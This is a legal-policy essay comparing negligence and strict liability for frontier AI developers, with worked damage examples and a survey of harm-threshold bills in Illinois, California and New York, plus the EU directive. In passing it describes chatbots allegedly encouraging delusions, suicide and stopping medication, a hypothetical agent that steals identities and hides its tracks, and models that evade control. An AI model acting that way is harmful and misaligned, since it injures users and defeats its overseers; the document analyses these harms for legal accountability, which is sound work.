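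In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida held at an early stage that a chatbot is a product. This matters because some products liability rules do not require proof of carelessness, though others closely resemble negligence. In April 2026, another federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Neither ruling decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that a separate suit for the mother's estate has joined a dozen others in a California state court.

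OpenAI is also asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

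Governments and advocacy groups have asked courts for more than damages. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states want financial penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can guarantee that the models respect human values, according to Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată*. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies are suing for an injunction against five developers under California's unfair competition law. An injunction could require precautions that a developer would not take just to avoid damages too large for it to pay, but the court would have to know which precautions to order.

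A large developer could probably pay the damages in most of the cases about individual deaths, so strict liability would have the advantage it usually has when the injurer is solvent. The argument for negligence is different when an accident could bankrupt the developer.

### Harms too large to pay for

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a defence of negligence, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage, while the other carries a 1% risk of doing $5 trillion but is much more profitable. Under strict liability, either accident would cost the developer everything it has, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer one, because a jury might then find that it had taken reasonable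 care.

Suppose the developer has $900 billion. Under strict liability, either release exposes it to an expected loss of $9 billion. Under negligence, if a court would always excuse the safer release and always condemn the other, choosing the safer one would save the developer $9 billion in expected liability. If that choice reduced the chance of liability by only 20 percentage points, it would save $1.8 billion. Ramakrishnan is right that even a modest improvement in the odds creates a large incentive. But a developer that could earn an extra $10 billion from the more dangerous release would still choose it under either rule, even though it adds $40 billion of expected harm.

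Both accidents are equally likely, so this example is about severity. Under negligence, the developer gains from choosing the release with the smaller accident only because the court would find that release reasonable and the other negligent. If a third option would do $3 trillion of damage and the court also considered it reasonable, the developer would gain nothing by reducing the possible damage to $1 trillion.

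Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence, a developer's chief lawyer can tell its executives that better testing and safeguards offer some protection against bankruptcy. Under strict liability, the lawyer cannot make that argument for catastrophes, so businesspeople and programmers may have more influence over safety decisions.

His second example, in a footnote, deals with the probability of harm instead. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in harm. It can choose a basic safety regime that costs $10 million and lowers the risk to 1%, an advanced one that costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%, or a comprehensive one that costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely the court's view of reasonable care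 matches the reductions in risk.

He does not calculate the developer's costs, so the table and the calculations after it are not his. They treat each price as the total cost of a regime and initially assume that courts judge care accurately and that a careless developer pays after every catastrophe. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence requiring advanced | Developer's cost, negligence requiring comprehensive |
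|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Under negligence, it adopts the advanced regime if the court requires that regime, because complying costs $50 million and the cheapest alternative costs $60 million. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, the developer doesn't comply and chooses the basic one again. The less demanding standard therefore produces more safety, as with the realistic standards described earlier.

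If the court requires the comprehensive regime, the developer would need about $30 billion in assets to choose it under negligence and $37.5 billion under strict liability, so the two rules lead to different choices only for developers with assets between those amounts. If the court requires the advanced regime, the figures are $4 billion and $8 billion, so Ramakrishnan's developer, with $5 billion, would choose it only under negligence. Under that standard, a developer with more than $37.5 billion would choose the safer comprehensive regime under strict liability, but negligence would give it no reason to go beyond the advanced regime.

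The result also depends on courts judging accurately. Even if courts always excuse a developer that uses the advanced regime, the developer will adopt it only if it expects to be held liable more than 80% of the time with the basic one. At 70%, the basic regime would cost $45 million including expected damages, less than the advanced one.

Plaintiffs must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused their injury. Weil argues that this will be difficult with AI, because a plaintiff who shows that a developer skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented the harm. In the example, half of the catastrophes under the basic regime would also have happened under the advanced one. If courts could identify those cases and excused the developer in them, the basic regime would cost the developer only $35 million in total, and the developer would not adopt the advanced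 one. The assets it would need for liability to induce it to adopt the two better regimes would rise to $8 billion and $37.5 billion, the same as under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, held that a jury may infer causation when conduct was wrongful because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind then happened. A developer that expected courts to take this approach would plan on paying damages after every catastrophe, which would restore the advantage of negligence in the example.

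### Malfunctions as evidence of carelessness

Victims may find it hard to prove what a developer did wrong. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to check their claims or establish liability. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a jury infer negligence when a model misbehaves egregiously, for example by encouraging a user's suicide. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

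This would help victims without formally abandoning negligence, but it would also make careful developers liable more often. Ramakrishnan says that a developer would keep some incentive to limit catastrophic harm because it would still have a small but meaningful chance of escaping liability. But in his second example a small chance is not enough, because even a developer certain to lose with the basic regime would adopt the advanced one only if that gave it more than a 60% chance of winning.

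Ramakrishnan accepts that a narrow form of strict products liability might be better overall. Such a rule could give developers weaker incentives where they might go bankrupt but stronger ones where they can pay, and it would compensate more victims. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also argue that no single rule suits every kind of AI harm. One difficulty with dividing cases by size of harm is that a developer often chooses its precautions before it knows whether a fault will injure one user or shut down a power grid.

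Strict liability for malfunctions could also discourage safety measures, depending on how courts define a malfunction. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, considers defining a malfunction by what the manufacturer intended. If a developer programs a filter to block harmful content, every harmful answer that gets through is contrary to that intention and counts as a malfunction, even if no filter could have caught it. He calls this a "perfection tax". It would also fall on precautions that reduce the severity of harm, such as a system meant to stop an attack before it spreads.

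### The case for strict liability

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should impose strict liability on the development of frontier AI, as they do on blasting with dynamite or keeping tigers. The usual test is whether an activity is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon because of the computing power it needs, but expects disagreement about the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* supports the same approach, and a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would settle the matter by declaring the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous.

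Weil's main reason for favouring strict liability is that nobody yet knows which precautions are good enough. A developer might use every accepted technique for making a model follow human intentions and still release one that helps someone shut down a city's power supply. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that is told to start a profitable business, then steals people's identities and covers its tracks. To win a negligence case, the victims would have to name a precaution that would have prevented this, and there may not be one that a court would recognise. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer liable in such a case if neither the user nor an intermediary could reasonably have foreseen the agent's conduct.

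Strict liability would leave the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its own systems best. Weil expects this to encourage measures beyond current standards, such as different system designs, more research into how models work, and long internal trials before release. Another advantage, in his view, is that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that a developer should pay for harm that happens.

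Choi questions whether developers have the knowledge this argument assumes. He argues that if they do not know how to avoid harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability punishes them without drawing out any useful information. He accepts that this outcome would suit critics who think AI is not ready for public release.

Choi's objection is weaker when applied to limiting the severity of harm than to preventing it. A developer may not know how to stop a model from misbehaving in an unforeseen way but still know how to limit the number of users exposed, restrict what the model can reach, or shut it down quickly. Strict liability rewards those measures even if the cause of the misbehaviour is unknown. Developers can also pay for research, though Weil concedes that they would still do too little of it because other companies benefit from the results. He suggests prizes and public subsidies.

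For harm beyond what a developer can pay, Weil proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a catastrophic risk, rather than a return to negligence.

### Whether to release a model at all

Weil also extends his point about SUVs and activity levels to AI. He expects courts to ask whether a developer used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built a model that was so poorly understood. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent.

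Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law. Releasing a risky model can be described either as carelessness in releasing models or as too much of the activity, and he finds the first description more natural. Courts have also held that doing something that nobody could do safely can be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

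Ramakrishnan attributes courts' unwillingness to question a driver's choice of a longer, prettier route to social customs. No similar custom allows a company to release a dangerous model on the grounds that its behaviour is hard to predict. He found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks such a defence would invite punitive damages. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

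These replies show that negligence can apply to a decision to release a model, but not that it makes developers pay for the harm that a reasonable release still causes. The standard in *Lance* is also hard to meet, since few useful models would be too harmful for anyone to use, although a jury could apply a looser one. If a court would accept the release as reasonable, the developer has no financial reason to consider whether a less powerful model would serve most customers nearly as well.

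Ramakrishnan's broader objection to strict liability is that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. A model that finds weaknesses in software may help attackers, but it may help many more people repair their systems. Suppose releasing one would earn its developer $100 million, bring other people $500 million in benefits and cause $300 million in expected harm. Release would leave society $300 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose $200 million and so withhold the model. Under negligence, a court could find the release reasonable. Where the threat of lawsuits might still deter valuable releases, judges could also dismiss weak claims early.

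Weil replies in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if faster development is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm through higher prices. This argument works for benefits that customers pay for, but not for benefits to people who never buy anything from the developer, such as users of repaired software.

As with the plant that made a cheap medicine, a subsidy could preserve the outside benefits without weakening the incentive for safety. Suppose monitoring that costs $20 million would reduce the expected harm from $300 million to $200 million without making the model less useful. If the government kept strict liability and paid the developer $150 million to release the model, the developer would release it and buy the monitoring, even if no court could observe the monitoring. The government would have to estimate the outside benefits to set the payment,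 but a court that weighs those benefits under negligence needs a similar estimate.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether one that finds weaknesses in complicated code does. Courts could best draw the line by comparing risks and benefits, which they already do in negligence cases. A court that drew the line at a particular capability would create another threshold, and developers might stop just short of it. Strict liability for everything a frontier developer does would avoid that problem, but it would also cover harmless models. Their developers would seldom owe damages but would have to defend more claims.

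Weil does not appear to have published a reply to the article. He and Ramakrishnan had disagreed earlier about how much to expect from tort law. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave it a supporting role alongside regulation, and Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability addresses the core problem directly. Ramakrishnan's later defence of negligence is consistent with his earlier view. He regards negligence as the best basis for tort liability but thinks that tort liability of any kind is inadequate without regulation.

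### Testing and disclosure

Ramakrishnan argues that liability of any kind, not only for recklessness, can discourage developers from learning about their own risks, and he points to similar behaviour in litigation over toxic substances. A company can present thorough tests as proof of reasonable care, but a plaintiff may use the same records to help prove that the model caused an injury or to win punitive damages. Regulators can demand tests or disclosures from makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods. He sees no comparable regime for AI, although California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose safety protocols.

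Plaintiffs can use what a developer publishes against it. In a recent wrongful death suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that they cite OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, which treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to set a firm limit and could have set one for medication. OpenAI has not yet answered in court. In the Raine case, by contrast, OpenAI cites its published safety scores in its defence. The two cases show that disclosure can help either side, but not how often developers avoid testing or publishing because of lawsuits.

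Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem at best. A plaintiff would no longer need evidence of carelessness, but evidence of serious fault would still increase awards for pain and suffering and could still lead to punitive damages. Evidence that the model caused the harm would also matter more, because it would be enough to make even a careful developer pay.

His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, there may be logs of an attacker using it. If the attacker runs a private copy, victims may never be able to prove which model was involved. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack. If the model stays on the developer's servers, staff can cut the attacker off, so the harm is $100 million, and victims can always use the logs to prove the model's role. If the weights are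 published, nobody can stop the attack, so the harm is $300 million, and victims can prove the model's role only one time in five.

Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $10 million if it keeps the model on its servers and $6 million if it publishes the weights, so it saves money by publishing them even though this triples the harm. Under negligence, if a court would find the hosted release reasonable and the open one careless, the developer expects to pay nothing for hosting the model and $6 million for publishing the weights. Negligence is better here because it is easy to observe how the model was released but hard to establish what caused the harm. If victims could prove the model's role in more than a third of cases, strict liability would also favour the hosted release. Proportional damages could have a similar effect.

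Negligence also helps inform the public, because plaintiffs who must prove fault have a reason to search a company's records and publicise what they find. Ramakrishnan cites work suggesting that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it pays, though the original studies, from 1983 and 1993, concern corporate offending and fraud rather than accidents. He doubts that courts should make injured people prove fault just to bring out this information. Plaintiffs will often look for it anyway, since evidence of serious wrongdoing increases what they can recover.

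The information that matters most for severity may never come out in a lawsuit. A developer that estimates how much damage a model could do, or practises stopping an attack, may find weaknesses that no accident has revealed. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce these risks. Kierans and colleagues propose systematic safety documentation, drawing on liability in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software. Mandatory tests and records would make it harder for a developer to protect itself by staying ignorant, though plaintiffs could still use the results against it. A developer that expected this might do only the required tests.

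## Harm thresholds in AI bills and statutes

Several American bills and statutes on frontier AI set a threshold of harm, typically 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, but its legal effect varies widely. Under SB 3444, an Illinois bill, a careless developer would be liable only for harm below the threshold. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would make even a careful developer liable for harm that reaches it. In the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted, the threshold defines the dangers that developers must plan for and does not affect damages.

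How a harm threshold affects severity depends on what a developer owes just below it and just above it. The table compares these bills and statutes with the European Union's new Product Liability Directive and with two certification schemes, under which private bodies check a developer's safety measures. "Ordinary law" means mainly negligence, with some products liability.

| Text | Line | Liability below the line | Liability above the line | Public penalty | Latest status |
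|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | Ordinary law | None without intent or recklessness, if the developer published safety documents | None tied to the harm | Returned to committee, May 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or major infrastructure disruption | Ordinary law | Strict, for all the harm | Up to $5 million per violation, with no limit for infrastructure | Model text, July 2026 |
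| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
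| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Ball's certification proposal, with its optional line | $500 million of damage, or a number of deaths | None for users' misuse, unless the developer was grossly negligent or worse | Ordinary law, or a presumption of reasonable care | Loss of certification | Proposal, 2025 |
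| California SB 813 | None | Ordinary law, with audits as evidence | The same | None | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None | Strict, for defective products | The same | None | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. This protection is narrower than news reports sometimes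 suggest. If a criminal directed a model step by step in an attack on a bank, ordinary law would probably still apply, however much damage the attack did.

Within its scope, a developer that was negligent but not reckless, and had published the required documents, would owe for property damage

D(h) = h if h is less than $1 billion, and 0 if h is $1 billion or more.

A developer would owe $900 million for $900 million of damage but nothing for $1.1 billion, so it could save money if an accident got worse. Under a $1 billion cap, it would still owe $1 billion for the worse accident.

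Suppose a negligent developer faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $1.1 billion of damage. A faster shutdown system would cost $1 million a year and limit the damage to $900 million, reducing expected harm by $2 million a year. Without the system, the developer would pay nothing unless a court found the omission reckless. With it, the developer would spend $1 million a year and expect to pay another $9 million in damages. It would therefore install the system only if it thought a finding of recklessness was more than about 91% likely. Few executives would reason so coldly, and an email setting out this calculation might prove recklessness, but the bill would still give them no financial reason to install the system.

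The threshold for injuries is much lower in dollar terms than the threshold for property damage. If each serious injury does $1 million of harm, a negligent developer owes $99 million when it seriously injures 99 people and nothing when it seriously injures 100. In a dispute over damages, the developer would want to prove that a hundredth person was seriously hurt and the first 99 would want to prove the opposite, which reverses their usual roles.

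To qualify for the shield, a developer must publish a safety protocol and, at release, a summary of its risk assessments. The protocol must cover testing, security and safeguards, as well as the measures most likely to reduce severity, which are monitoring the deployed model and responding to critical harm. But the developer has to follow the protocol only "prior to the release". Read literally, this would let a developer describe a good monitoring system, neglect it after release and keep the shield, unless a court found the neglect reckless.

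A developer need not publish new documents for a model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risk from one it has already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify without the documents by accepting the EU's safety requirements for such models or by letting a federal agency test its models.

OpenAI supported the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that its approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The argument for some kind of shield is better than critics usually allow because, as Ramakrishnan's examples show, a developer that a catastrophe would bankrupt may take more care if doing so lets it escape liability. However, SB 3444 shields a developer that publishes a protocol and follows it until release.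 The developer chooses what the protocol requires, so one with weak safeguards could qualify as easily as one with strong safeguards.

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the injurer's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for so little. Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable when a model causes even one child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

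The bill's sponsor filed it in February 2026, and the Senate extended the committee deadline three times. The last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) is the bill's return to the Assignments committee on 22 May.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act, which the Future of Life Institute wrote for state legislatures to adopt, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Other claims, including negligence, would remain available for harm of any size.

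A negligent developer would therefore pay for the harm on both sides of the line, at least where victims could prove negligence. The jump applies to a developer that took reasonable care. For property damage it would owe

D(h) = 0 if h is $1 billion or less, and h if h is more than $1 billion.

This is a trigger, so above the line the developer also owes for the first billion.

Suppose a careful developer faces a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would do $3 billion of damage. A faster shutdown system costs $5 million a year and would limit the damage to $900 million. The developer buys it because it cuts expected liability by $30 million a year. Regular shutdown drills would cost another $2 million a year and limit the damage to $400 million, preventing a further $5 million of expected harm each year. If no court would notice that the drills were missing, the developer has no financial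 reason to hold them. A developer already certain to be found negligent for some other reason would hold them, because it would also have to pay for damage below the threshold.

Near the threshold, the same developer might spend far too much on prevention. A measure that reduced the damage from $1.05 billion to $950 million would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year but save the developer $10.5 million. In practice, the jump at the threshold is less sharp because nobody can predict the damage from an AI accident this precisely. The infrastructure test makes it less sharp still, since nobody knows exactly when a disruption becomes "significant".

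Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability mainly on the ground that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. The same is true of a smaller accident that kills 20 people. The institute's companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would help some victims of smaller accidents by treating frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Those victims could recover damages if they proved that the model was defective. A careful developer whose model had no defect would still face a jump in liability at the threshold.

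The bill also keeps negligence for accidents that most frontier developers could afford and adds strict liability for the largest accidents, where insolvency is most likely to weaken it. This matters less for the richest developers, which could pay for an accident of several billion dollars. For a smaller developer, the bill would remove much of the financial incentive that negligence law provides to take reasonable care against a ruinous accident.

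A legislature could remove the jump in liability at $1 billion by making careful developers strictly liable only for harm above that amount. Victims of an accident that caused $1.1 billion in damage would then recover only $100 million unless they could prove negligence or a defect. Strict liability from the first dollar would remove the jump without this drawback, but would bring many more small claims to court.

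### Counting harm over twelve months

Deaths and injuries count towards the model bill's threshold whether they come from one event or from all of a developer's models over any 12-month period. A developer therefore could not avoid the threshold by dividing its business among several models, and many small accidents could together count as a catastrophe.

This could matter for harms like those in the current chatbot lawsuits, which involve one or a few deaths each. Suppose a developer takes reasonable care, but its models still cause nine deaths a month, or 108 a year. If damages are $5 million per death, it owes $540 million. If it prevents one death a month, the yearly total falls to 96 and it owes nothing. The improvement prevents $60 million of harm and saves the developer $540 million. A developer whose models cause five deaths a month already owes nothing, so it would save nothing by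 preventing one a month.

A developer well above the threshold pays for every further death or injury its models cause, which is close to full strict liability, while one well below it faces ordinary law. Which side a developer falls on may depend more on how many users it has than on how dangerous its models are. If two developers' models are equally dangerous per user, the one with ten times as many users is much more likely to cross the threshold. Treating larger developers more strictly has some merit, because negligence law gives developers little reason to limit how widely people use their models. But it would also make a popular and fairly safe model more expensive to run than an obscure and dangerous one.

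The count would make lawsuits harder to pursue. A family that could prove a model caused one suicide would also have to prove at least 99 other deaths, which are probably the subject of other suits or of none. The developer might be strictly liable for a death in January only because of what happened in November. The six-year limitation period would give families time to find out whether it was, but the developer could not know in January what another accident would cost it.

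The bill's threshold for property damage is more than $1 billion "in the aggregate" over 12 months, and it does not explicitly require that one developer's models caused all of the damage. A court would probably infer that requirement, because otherwise one company's accident could put another company over the threshold.

The bill would make frontier developers that contributed to the same model jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect full damages from any one of them, which could then seek contributions from the rest. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release. The bill has no such time limit or foreseeability requirement for other models. If courts treated the open-weight clause as a limit on liability, publishing the weights could reduce a developer's liability even though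 it makes an attack harder to stop.

### Laws that penalise broken duties

California's SB 1047 was the best-known early attempt to put a harm threshold into AI law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $10 million, whether the damage was $600 million or $6 billion.

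A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called the bill's rules and penalties reasonable but argued that developers should also be strictly liable for harm that arises from the inherent dangers of their systems. Strict liability would have tied what developers pay to the size of the harm, which the penalties did not do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive and large-scale models, according to the veto message quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). He then convened a group of experts to propose a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

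SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed it closely. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three laws' definitions and enforcement nearly identical and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard. In each state, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so victims cannot sue under it.

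All three laws use a harm threshold to define catastrophic risk. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the harm in Illinois must arise from a single incident involving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Many separate deaths over a year would therefore not count together, although they would under the model bill.

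Large developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In Illinois, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making misleading statements, skipping a required audit or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

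These penalties can depend on how serious the violation was, but not directly on how much harm followed. Suppose a developer's framework promises shutdown drills every three months, and the developer skips them. The maximum penalty is $1 million whether there is no accident or one that does $10 billion of damage that the drills would have halved. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. If the drills cost more than $1 million a year, the threat of a first penalty would not be enough to make the developer hold them.

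However, the state can enforce these duties before a catastrophe, while the developer is still solvent. The duties can also cover precautions that a court would struggle to observe. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their frameworks. The auditor can much more easily establish whether a developer held its drills than a jury can after an accident. If the audit report shows that the developer did not, victims may be able to use it to help prove negligence under ordinary law, where damages do rise with the harm.

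A developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less in its framework. The framework must address subjects such as risk thresholds, security and incident response, but a promise to hold "appropriate" exercises is harder to break than a promise to hold four drills a year. Auditing compliance with a vague promise may reveal little.

Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Early reports could make the harm less severe if other companies or the authorities can still act. However, the maximum penalty for a late report is the same whether or not the delay made the harm worse.

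### Certification in exchange for protection

In 2025 two proposals offered developers protection from lawsuits if a private body certified their safety measures. Under one, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), a government commission would license several such bodies, which would set standards and audit developers every year. A certified developer would not be liable in tort when users misused its models, but it would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

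Ball compares frontier models to electricity and the telephone network. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. He argues that nobody could afford to pay for every misuse of a technology as general as intelligence, and that one bad ruling by inexpert judges and juries could set back the whole American industry. He also objects to the cost of lawsuits, since only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries.

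The phone comparison is less convincing for the severity of harm, because a developer that hosts its own model can often cut off an attacker. Under Ball's main proposal, a certified developer that was slow to cut off an attacker would owe nothing, whether the delay cost victims $10 million or $10 billion. Limiting the harm would then depend on whether the certifying body required good monitoring and checked it. The body might do this better than a court, since its auditors could watch the developer's staff practise their response.

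Ball says legislators could limit the protection to harm below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, the developer might lose the protection completely or receive only a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could rebut. If developers lost the protection completely, a negligent one would owe nothing for $499 million of damage from misuse and the full amount for $501 million. Ball's optional threshold would make negligent developers liable for the largest accidents, while SB 3444 would protect them from that liability.

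Under Ball's proposal, one developer's accident could also affect other developers. If the commission found that a certifying body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose protection. Ball expects this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. A careful developer might also lose its protection because of a competitor's accident that it could do little to prevent.

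The first version of California's SB 813 went further than Ball. Certification would have been a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. In an example from the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach in which developers would do only what certification required. It also feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards.

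Under one harm threshold in that version, the attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused "significant harm". The developer would still not have been liable for its negligence. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill did not define "significant harm".

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed the presumption too. The version that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to undergo an audit. If someone sues a developer, the fact that it had an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

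SB 813 therefore leaves a developer's marginal liability almost unchanged. An audit might lower the chance that a court finds negligence, but a developer that loses still pays for all the harm. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out when opposing the original bill that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards.

### The European Union's removal of two limits

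The EU has moved away from thresholds on the amount of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect in its product causes certain kinds of harm, although it can often avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

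The 1985 directive had a floor of 500 euros for property damage. It also let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million euros. Germany set its cap at 85 million. The new directive has neither the floor nor the optional cap.

Countries had interpreted the floor in two ways. Germany imposed liability only for the excess over it, so claimants bore the first 500 euros themselves and someone with 600 euros of damage recovered 100. Britain, then a member state, treated the floor as a trigger, barring claims for 275 pounds or less but allowing larger ones in full. The amounts were too small to affect a producer's precautions much, except perhaps when a defect did minor damage to many people.

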